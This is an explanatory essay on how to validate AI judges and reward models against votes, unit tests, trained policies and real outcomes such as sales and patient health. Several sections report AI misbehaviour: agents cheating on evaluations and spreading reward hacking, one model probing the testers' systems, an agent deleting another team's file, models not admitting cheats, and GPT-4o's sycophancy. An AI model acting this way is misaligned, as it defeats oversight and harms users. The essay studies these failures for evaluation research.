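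Checking whether annotators agree would not reveal the problem, because deferring to the judge would make their labels look more reliable without making them more accurate. Two annotators who both deferred in this way would agree on 76 percent of the answers instead of 68 percent, because they would share some of the judge's errors.

Annotators who deferred to the judge only when it was right would improve the labels, and a good draft may well help someone who is tired or lacks expertise. But the developer can't tell from the agreement figures whether annotators also defer when the judge is wrong. To find out, the developer can have other annotators label a random sample of the answers without seeing the drafts, and compare the two sets of labels.

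### When preference is the goal

Preference is sometimes very close to the ultimate criterion. If someone wants a joke, a bedtime story or a pleasant conversation, whether they like the result is most of what matters. Style may then be part of what makes the answer good. Arena was surprised to find that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, and suggested that some users were asking the chatbot to make fun of them.

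In Fradkin and colleagues' analysis, accuracy mattered more to voters than any other feature. An answer that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 in 73 percent of cases, so voters were better at rejecting bad answers than at telling a good answer from a perfect one. Votes may be adequate for a developer who only needs a judge to weed out bad answers.

If the aim is to please users, two voters can disagree and both be right, since one may like tables and the other hate them. A supervisor's personal taste, by contrast, is a source of error, because the employer wants to know how well an employee works. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a user with average tastes would prefer an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54 percent of the time, yet 42 percent of users prefer the answer without. They also simulated a service that picks one of ten models' answers for each request.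 Users would prefer its choice to the best single model's answer 54 percent of the time if it used only the request to choose, and 65 percent if it also used the user's tastes. They collected no new votes to confirm this, but the gap suggests that a judge trained to match the average voter would miss much of what individual users want.

It also matters whose votes the developer collects. The people who vote on Scale AI's leaderboard have a median age of 31, and 57 percent of them hold an advanced or professional degree. A judge that predicts their votes well may be a poor guide to what older people or those with less formal education want from a chatbot. Voters' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that they have risen, based on months of Arena votes about models that stayed the same. A judge validated on votes from two years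 ago may therefore rate answers more highly than voters would now.

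## What is wrong with automatically checked results as the criterion?

An automatic check avoids the main faults of a vote. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. It applies the same standard to every solution, no matter how long or cheerful the explanation is. An answer key does the same for arithmetic problems. Like a company's production records, such checks can be dependable but cover only part of the work.

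### Code that passes its tests

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, whose code is public. Each problem is a bug report or request that a human developer has already dealt with. An AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a proposed change to that code. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the developer's fix, which the system never sees, and doesn't break anything that worked before.

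A project's maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, want more from a patch than passing tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) Some of the rejected code was clumsy or ignored the project's standards. Other patches broke something elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the problem.

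METR adjusted the estimate for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, compared with 35 points without it. The adjustment is correct if the maintainers' only mistakes were rejecting good patches, but if they also approved some bad ones, the adjusted rates are too high.

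METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives more detail on what the tests leave out, though from a much smaller sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38 percent of its attempts passed the original developers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that a project could use without changes. The table shows how common each fault was.

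| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Percentages based on four patches are very rough. But outside the core function, the patches that passed had nearly as many faults as those that failed, so the test results were almost no guide to the rest of the work. METR's staff estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work each on average, whereas the original developers took about 1.3 hours for a whole task.

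The tests are therefore a deficient criterion. If a judge marks a patch down for missing documentation and the patch passes the tests, the judge appears to have made a mistake. How much this matters depends on what the code is for. The projects in both studies have strict standards because many people must maintain the code for years. Someone who wants a script to rename their holiday photos may need only code that works, so the tests could be an almost complete criterion for them.

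The size of the gap may also have changed. The agents in the larger study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. It also found some evidence that approval was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading models.

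### Faulty tests

Some tests check for things that don't matter. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying engineers to remove the bad problems from an older benchmark. It later audited 138 of the 500 problems that remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 percent of those 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow. One set of tests works only if the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem's description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description mentions a single bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.

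OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model could not solve them consistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark is flawed, well above the 5 to 10 percent that the research group Epoch AI estimated. METR found less of a problem in practice. When its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had failed a valid patch. These findings are compatible, because OpenAI examined the hardest problems, and an overly narrow test doesn't change the result for a patch that was wrong anyway.

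OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's newer SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249. Besides overly strict tests and vague descriptions, the reviews found tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named insufficient coverage as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks, compared with only 4.1 percent in the agent review.

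The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would score only about 70 percent from those tasks, so at least about 10 points of the 80.3 must come from broken ones.

An answer key can be too narrow in the same way. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. If the key listed only "red", the other six would count as wrong, and so would a judge's decision to accept any of them.

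These faults are easy to miss because they are consistent. A developer who runs the same tests on the same patch twice will normally get the same result, so the criterion will look highly reliable.

### Answers in the training data

An AI system may also pass because it has seen the answer before. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, and many developers train their models on public code. To check for such training-data leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problem descriptions. Gemini gave the details of one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

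Leakage and narrow tests make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. An equally able system that had not memorized the setting would probably have failed.

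Leakage is a form of criterion contamination. It raises a system's pass rate on old problems without making the system better at new ones. If one system has seen more of the answers than another, a judge that assesses their work correctly will appear to underrate the system that has seen more.

The judge's training data may also have included the answers. If the judge has memorized the original fix and approves patches that resemble it, it will agree with the tests very often, even on details as arbitrary as a function name, because the tests also come from that fix. It would lose this advantage on new problems.

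Developers can avoid most of this by writing new problems and keeping them private. That costs more than collecting problems from public projects, and private problems can still have bad tests.

### Passing without doing the task

Agents sometimes pass a check by cheating, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, an agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the software that ran the test. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set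 off a security alert.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates of attempted cheating for several models over 475 runs each, including 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Many of these attempts presumably failed. AISI reads the records of its published evaluations by hand and believes no successful cheat has inflated the results.

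Without such a check, the inflation can be large. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating, so 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating.

Suppose a developer validates two judges on 1,000 runs with these rates. In 261 runs the agent solves the task, in 154 it passes by cheating, and in 585 it fails. The first judge reads the record of each run and approves only the 261 honest solutions. The second looks for the correct flag and approves all 415 passes.

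| Judge | Correlation with passing | Correlation with honestly solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Looks for the flag | 1.00 | 0.71 |

A developer who uses passing the automatic check as the criterion will choose the second judge. The first will seem too harsh because it rejects more than a third of the runs that passed. All of those rejections are correct, but the developer can find that out only by reading some of the runs where the judge and the check disagree.

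Cheating also distorts comparisons between whole systems, because some systems cheat far more than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and a check that measured only free space would count that run as a success.

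We can't subtract Gray Swan's rates from the scores on another benchmark, because opportunities for cheating vary between benchmarks. But differences of this size could easily reverse a ranking. If one system solves 50 percent of its tasks without cheating, and another passes 60 percent but cheats in a third of those passes, the second has solved only 40 percent. A judge that ranks the first system higher is right, but it would be marked wrong if we checked it against the pass rates.

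More runs may not average this out, especially when agents work in teams, because one early cheat can contaminate a whole team's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent did.

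Test makers can close some of the loopholes, but in other cases testers have stopped using the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Asking agents whether they cheated can't replace reading the records. In AISI's experiments, models often failed to mention their cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as minimums because the search will have missed some cases. If a developer uses such a search to correct the criterion, a cheat that fools both the search and the judge will still count as a success, and the judge will be scored as correct for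 accepting it.

### The trained policy as the criterion

Developers also use automatically checked results to validate a reward model indirectly, by training a policy with it and then testing the policy. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer picks a starting policy and a set of requests.
2. The policy writes answers to the requests, and the reward model scores them.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It usually maximises the average score minus λ × D, where D measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and λ sets the strength of this penalty.
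4. After a certain amount of training, the developer runs the policy on a set of benchmarks and averages the results.
5. The developer repeats the process with other reward models, then compares the policies' results with the reward models' scores on a benchmark of their own.

The final result depends on the reward model, but also on the starting policy, the requests, the algorithm and the amount of training. A mediocre reward model may get good results with a strong starting policy, and a good one may achieve little with a policy that rarely writes a good answer for it to reward. This is opportunity bias, the same problem that arises when salespeople are judged by their sales but some have better territories. It makes results from different laboratories hard to compare.

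Giving every reward model the same starting policy and training removes the unfair advantage of a better policy, but that set-up may still suit some reward models more than others. Similarly, if a company sends all its salespeople to hospitals, it learns who sells best to hospitals, but the person who would sell best to farms might do badly there.

*RewardBench 2* found such an effect. In its benchmark, a reward model scores four answers to each request, usually one good and three bad, and the result is how often the good one gets the highest score. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Poor reward models improved it less, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised its average to roughly 60.

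This held only for reward models that suited the policy. Reward models built from a different line of models than the policy did much worse, and some with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. Results also fell sharply when a reward model was trained on different kinds of requests from those used to train the policy. Benchmark accuracy predicted results far better when the reward models only picked one of 16 finished answers. In that setting, the correlation between accuracy and results was 0.87 across 113 reward models.

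Earlier work had also found low or negative correlations with training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated with worse policies. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training described above.) A mismatch between reward model and policy may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it, because an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly.

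*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a reward model trains a policy. Accuracy depends only on whether the better of two answers gets the higher score, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two answers to a request. A reward model that gives the better one 0.51 and the worse one 0.49 ranks them correctly but provides only a weak training signal. A reward model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 pushes the policy much harder towards the better answer, even if it makes more mistakes on other requests.

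Razin and colleagues call the variance of the scores, across the answers that the policy is likely to write, the *reward variance*. They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller and everything else is equal, the lower limit on training time is ten times higher. As the variance approaches zero, training can take arbitrarily long, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

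They tested this on a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true measure of quality, so they could measure accuracy exactly. They made one perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The other reward models ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but had about three to six times its reward variance. All the scores were on a common scale, so bigger numbers alone could not give a reward model an advantage.

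The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the training requests, one of the less accurate models even improved the policy more than the true standard did. With longer training, the less accurate models could lose their lead, because the policy's true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited their errors.

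After one training pass, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation means little because the researchers tested only a handful of reward models and had built one to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. A simple average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. When the researchers tried four public reward models on several starting policies, the best reward model depended on the policy.

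The amount of training can therefore decide which reward model looks best. A short run favours one that improves the policy quickly, while a long run may favour one with fewer errors for the policy to exploit. *RewardBench 2* used the best version of each policy saved during training. This is sensible for someone who will stop training at the best point, but it hides any damage the reward model would do later.

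Whether the criterion should include speed of learning depends on how the judge will be used. If a developer wants a reward model for one particular policy and has a fixed training budget, speed is part of success. If the developer instead wants to know whether the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, perhaps to use it as a gate, speed contaminates the criterion, and relying on the trained policy could lead to the wrong choice.

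### What such checks can validate

Sound tests are stronger evidence that a judge has wrongly approved code than that it has wrongly rejected it. Code that fails a sound test rarely does its job, so a judge that approves a lot of it is a poor judge of code. But when a judge rejects code that passes, it may have detected a problem that the tests don't cover. Tests can therefore show whether a judge recognises code that doesn't work, and an answer key can show whether it recognises a wrong sum.

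A judge that does well on such tasks may not do well on work that nobody can check automatically. It can assess a sum by redoing it and comparing the answers, a method that doesn't work for a letter of condolence. Tasks with good tests are also unrepresentative. METR notes that they may be more clearly defined than most, and that AI systems may be better at them because developers increasingly train on results that a program can score. If so, judges may well be better at them too, since they are usually language models with similar training.

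METR leaves open how well AI judges can provide a training reward for messier, more subjective work. High agreement with unit tests doesn't settle this, and low agreement doesn't always count against a judge. In *RewardBench 2*, a reward model's ability to spot off-topic answers correlated only weakly with how well it picked answers on other benchmarks. The paper attributes this partly to the fact that none of those benchmarks directly tests that ability. A developer who ignored the ability because of the weak correlation might end up with a judge that rewards fluent answers to the wrong question.

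## What is wrong with user behaviour and real-world results as the criterion?

Developers can collect user votes or run unit tests soon after an AI produces its output, or they can wait to see whether a customer pays, a patient recovers or a programmer finishes sooner. These later results are closer to Thorndike's ultimate criterion and harder to dismiss as matters of taste. But sales volume is also one of them, and it is still deficient and contaminated when developers validate an AI judge against it.

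### Sales on a matchmaking platform

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI judge's scores with sales on a large Chinese matchmaking platform. Parents sign up for their adult children, and a human or AI consultant tries to sell them a premium service for 469 yuan a month or 1,688 yuan a year. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the consultant in each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Chen and colleagues combined these scores into a weighted total and checked whether conversations with higher totals were more likely to end in a sale.

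A pilot of 14 conversations could not show whether better-scored conversations sell more, because it mostly compared human consultants with an AI. The three conversations that led to a sale had a lower average total score (2.48) than the eleven that didn't (2.70). But humans had conducted all three, and an AI had conducted ten of the other eleven. The researchers had also picked the human conversations for their success and the AI ones for high engagement. The AI scored well for remembering what customers had told it (3.7, against 2.6 for the humans) and badly for pacing (1.6 against 2.4). In six of its ten conversations, it kept trying to sell after the customer had turned it down at least three times.

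The main study covered 60 conversations, all with human consultants. The company's records confirmed that 25 of the conversations led to a payment. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with payment.

| Judge's score | Weight in the total | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Need elicitation (finding out what the customer wants) | 20% | 0.37 |
| Pacing (knowing when to press on and when to wait) | 20% | 0.35 |
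| Empathy | 20% | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 10% | 0.16 |
| Handling of objections | 15% | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 5% | 0.14 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | | 0.27 |

Better-scored conversations now led to more sales, so the apparent paradox was gone. But the total score predicted payment less well than two of its parts did. When Chen and colleagues raised the weight of pacing to 40 percent and dropped memory, the total's correlation with payment rose from 0.27 to 0.35. In their abstract, they call the original total equal-weighted, although its weights ran from 5 to 20 percent. Truly equal weights gave a correlation of only 0.23.

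These differences are uncertain because the sample is small. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.57 for the 0.37 figure and −0.24 to 0.28 for memory's 0.02. Chen and colleagues did not test whether need elicitation predicts payment better than the total does. They had devised the new weights from the pilot, so the 60 conversations were a partly independent test, but they also compared six sets of weights on those same conversations. In a stricter check, they fitted weights to three-quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest. Over four rounds, the fitted weights averaged 0.29 and equal weights 0.18, but each round tested only 15 conversations and the results varied greatly.

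The scores and the outcomes also come from the same conversations, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. The judge reads the whole transcript, including the customer's replies. A parent who arrives ready to buy will answer questions freely and raise few objections, which makes the consultant look good at both need elicitation and pacing. The parent's intention, which nobody measured, could therefore produce both the high score and the payment. The transcript may even show the customer agreeing to buy, in which case knowledge of the criterion would contaminate the predictor. Chen and colleagues suggest scoring only the early part of each conversation and checking whether those scores predict a later sale. They did rule out conversation length as an explanation, since the association between pacing and payment was slightly stronger after they controlled for it.

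Chen and colleagues argue that their results concern the list of qualities, not the judge's accuracy. In their view, memory doesn't matter to buyers, so a human judge using the same list would have found the same thing. That may be right, but they had no human scores to compare with the judge's. If Claude scored memory unreliably, random error alone could have pulled the correlation towards zero.

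### What a payment leaves out

Payment is a deficient criterion because it omits everything that happens after the sale. In half of the successful human conversations that Chen and colleagues examined, the customer lost trust in the service after paying, and 43 percent mentioned a refund. These figures are rough, because an AI model did much of the labelling and nobody checked its trust labels by hand. But the payment records don't include refunds, so a customer who demanded the money back the next day still counts as a success.

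Some of the buyers were elderly parents, unused to digital services, who paid on impulse late at night. The human consultants routinely closed sales by warning that the offer was scarce. Suppose a pushy consultant and a patient one each talk to 100 such parents. The pushy one makes ten sales, and six of those customers regret buying. The patient one makes seven sales, and one customer regrets buying. The pushy consultant has more sales, but the patient one has a larger number of satisfied customers, six compared with four.

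Whether a conversation ends in a payment also depends on the customer. Chen and colleagues classified 23 percent of 30 successful conversations as quick decisions, in which the customer bought because of an existing need. A consultant who happens to get several such customers has the same advantage as a salesperson with a rich territory.

Adjusting a judge's weights to predict sales builds both faults into the judge. The harm may be small in this case, because the quality that gained most weight, pacing, is the one on which a consultant loses marks for badgering people. But that was luck, because the same procedure would have given a large weight to "creates a sense of urgency" if that quality had been on the list and had correlated with payment at 0.50. And if willing buyers make a consultant look well paced, doubling the weight of pacing gives consultants more credit for having easy customers.

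Chen and colleagues partly deal with this by adding a safety gate. The company doesn't deploy a proposed AI consultant that fails any of a set of critical tests, such as quoting the right price or recognising a refusal, however high its quality score. In one round, the version with the better total (2.99 against 2.91) failed because it missed a polite refusal, and the company approved the other. A separate rule caps the quality score of any consultant that continues after three refusals.

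A gate of this kind prevents high sales from making up for a serious fault, which no choice of weights can guarantee. But it covers only the faults that somebody thought to test for. The scoring rules don't penalise urgency unless the consultant also overrides a refusal, and nothing in the gate measures regret. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gate should perhaps also take account of how vulnerable the customer is. For whatever passes the gate, they treat sales figures as the "ultimate criterion" for the quality score, and say that the evaluation needs recalibrating if better quality doesn't bring better sales. In Thorndike's sense, sales are only an actual criterion. If the platform found that its most honest consultants sold less, following this rule would mean changing the judge.

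### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

OpenAI had a similar problem with user approval. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review. Most of the automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers'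 vague unease and released the update.

The company finished the release on 25 April. By that Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions overnight. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

User approval had also influenced the training, because the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not isolate the effect of any one change. If the assessment is right, the model had learned to please users partly from the kind of feedback that OpenAI then used to test it, so OpenAI could expect a favourable A/B result whether or not the answers had become more useful. The votes in the medicines example were misleading for a similar reason.

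OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. This seems wise, although impressions are a fallible criterion too. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI gave no figures on how often they had felt uneasy about an update that proved harmless.

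### Good answers and patients' health

In medicine, AI systems that score well often help their users much less than those scores suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, hardly better than the 74 percent of those without it. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 percent. The trial did not test why the physicians benefited so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

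The problem also arises outside medicine. *ChatBench* (2025) compared how accurately a model answered each question on its own with how much people improved on that question when they could use the model. The correlation was only about 0.26. A judge that grades a model's own answers with perfect accuracy could therefore be a poor guide to which questions people will get right with the model's help.

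One problem is that people may misread good advice or react to it in unexpected ways. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 laypeople whether someone with certain symptoms needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only care at home. About half then saw ChatGPT's advice, and the rest saw advice from Ada, an app built for assessing symptoms. Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. ChatGPT's advice left the share almost unchanged, at 54.8 percent before and 54.2 percent after. Among cases that needed only care at home, ChatGPT's advice halved the share of correct decisions, from 16.3 to 8.1 percent. In separate interviews, some people said that a long list of possible illnesses, with the worst ones first, had confused them and made them want to see a doctor quickly. Participants in the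 trial could not ask ChatGPT questions, so a conversation might have helped them more.

Research in Kenya has followed the effects of AI advice through to patients. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), experienced family physicians rated answers to 507 written cases without knowing who or what had produced them. Five AI models scored higher than Kenyan doctors, many in their first year of practice, on nine of eleven measures. For accuracy and expert knowledge, the doctors averaged 2.76 out of 5 and the models between 4.25 and 4.73.

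In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested another model, GPT-4o, on real visits in a randomised trial at 16 Kenyan clinics. About half of the 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors there, were given a tool that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Reviewers judged a sample of the notes, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. Failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed more urgent care or suffered harm. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the difference could easily have been chance.

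The trial's results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so they don't show that the tool was useless. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Reviewers looked at 1,000 of the most serious warnings and considered 92 percent of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but the clinicians had followed only a fifth of them in full. The quality of the advice may not affect a patient's health, because the clinician may not act on it and the illness may clear up anyway.

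An earlier study of almost the same tool, in the same network of clinics, also tried AI judges. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool when physicians rated the records, and 22 percent fewer when GPT-4.1 rated them. By the usual standard GPT-4.1 was an excellent judge, because it agreed with the physicians more closely than they agreed with one another. But the tool also ran on an OpenAI model, and it had prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which perhaps included what another OpenAI model would look for. Korom and colleagues, whose study OpenAI funded, mention this possibility.

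Their data also show that 12.3 percent of patients who had received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for further treatment, compared with 7.9 percent of those who had received inappropriate ones. The researchers looked at this only after the study, and follow-up data were missing for about 60 percent of visits. Still, patients may well have wanted medicines they didn't need and gone elsewhere when they didn't get them. If so, a developer who took not going elsewhere as a sign of satisfaction, and counted it as a success, would mark a judge down for penalising needless antibiotics.

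### Perceived and measured benefit

Asking people whether a system helped them is much easier than measuring whether it did. All 36 clinicians who had the Kenyan tool and answered the survey said it improved their care, though the study found no significant difference in how patients felt a week later. The clinicians may have been right, since care can improve without a visible effect on patients when most of their illnesses are mild. A trial with software developers allows a more direct comparison between perceived and measured benefit.

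In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers recorded these times themselves, so they could report how long a task had taken. Their mistake was in estimating how long it would have taken without AI, which they could not observe.

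The slowdown result is now dated, because the developers used tools from the first half of 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that a follow-up in February 2026 found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers. The researchers considered even this result very weak evidence because of who had chosen to take part. But the gap between the developers' impressions and the measured result is still a reason for caution about validating any judge by asking users whether an answer saved them time.

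Counting output instead would not have solved the problem. Earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, but Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise both without getting more work done, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several. They therefore fixed the tasks before deciding which ones would allow AI. Measures of individual output can also miss burdens on other people. *Vibe Coding* reports data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted into 2026, while colleagues' review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster.

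### Delay, rare events and different users

The results that matter most often arrive late. A user clicks thumbs-up within seconds, but the harm from prolonged flattery takes months to appear. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Waiting longer creates another problem, because AI models change faster than jobs do. Agweyu and colleagues treated their last patients in July 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time newer models had overtaken GPT-4o. They also thought their 14 days of follow-up might have been too short. A developer who waits a year for a better criterion may validate a judge on the outputs of a system no longer in use.

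Important results are also often rare. Hospital admissions and deaths are the clearest evidence of bad care, but there were only 33 among more than 9,000 patients in the Kenyan trial. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would have taken over 100,000 patients. Their broader measure, treatment failure, was still so uncommon that they had planned the trial to detect only a halving of the rate or a larger drop.

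Rarity also lowers the validity coefficient, as it did for the judge that monitored an agent's million actions. Suppose that successes and failures differ in their average score by d standard deviations, and that a share p of all cases are successes. The correlation between score and success is then

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

In the matchmaking study, d was 0.56 for the weighted total. Of the 60 conversations, 25 led to a sale, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.27, which matches what Chen and colleagues found. But they had deliberately included many sales. Only 319 of the 59,316 conversations they sampled from, about 0.5 percent, led to a sale. With the same d, the correlation there would be 0.04, though the true d may differ because the researchers left out very short conversations. A developer who compared 0.27 from one study with 0.04 from another might reject the judge with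 the lower correlation even though it was no worse.

Finally, different systems serve different people, which creates opportunity bias. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that no single default personality could suit them all. Suppose two shops use different AI sales assistants. Assistant A is better than assistant B with both keen shoppers and casual browsers, but only 10 percent of A's visitors are keen, compared with half of B's.

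| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Keen shoppers who buy | 30% | 25% |
| Browsers who buy | 3% | 2% |
| Sales per 1,000 visitors, each in its own shop | 57 | 135 |
| Sales per 1,000 visitors, with visitors assigned at random | 111 | 89 |

Assistant B sells more than twice as much because of the customers it gets. An AI judge that correctly preferred A would look wrong.

### Random assignment

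The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to pool the shops' visitors and assign each one to an assistant at random. Keen shoppers then make up about 30 percent of each assistant's visitors, and A comes out ahead. This works even if nobody knows which visitors are keen or that keenness matters. Statistical adjustment can correct only for measured differences, which is why Chen and colleagues could control for the length of a conversation but not for the buyer's intention.

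A developer can use the same method to compare two judges. For each customer, both judges choose from the same set of draft replies, and a coin flip decides whose choice the customer receives. If customers who got the first judge's choices buy more, it is unlikely to be because more of them already intended to buy, since they were assigned to that judge at random.

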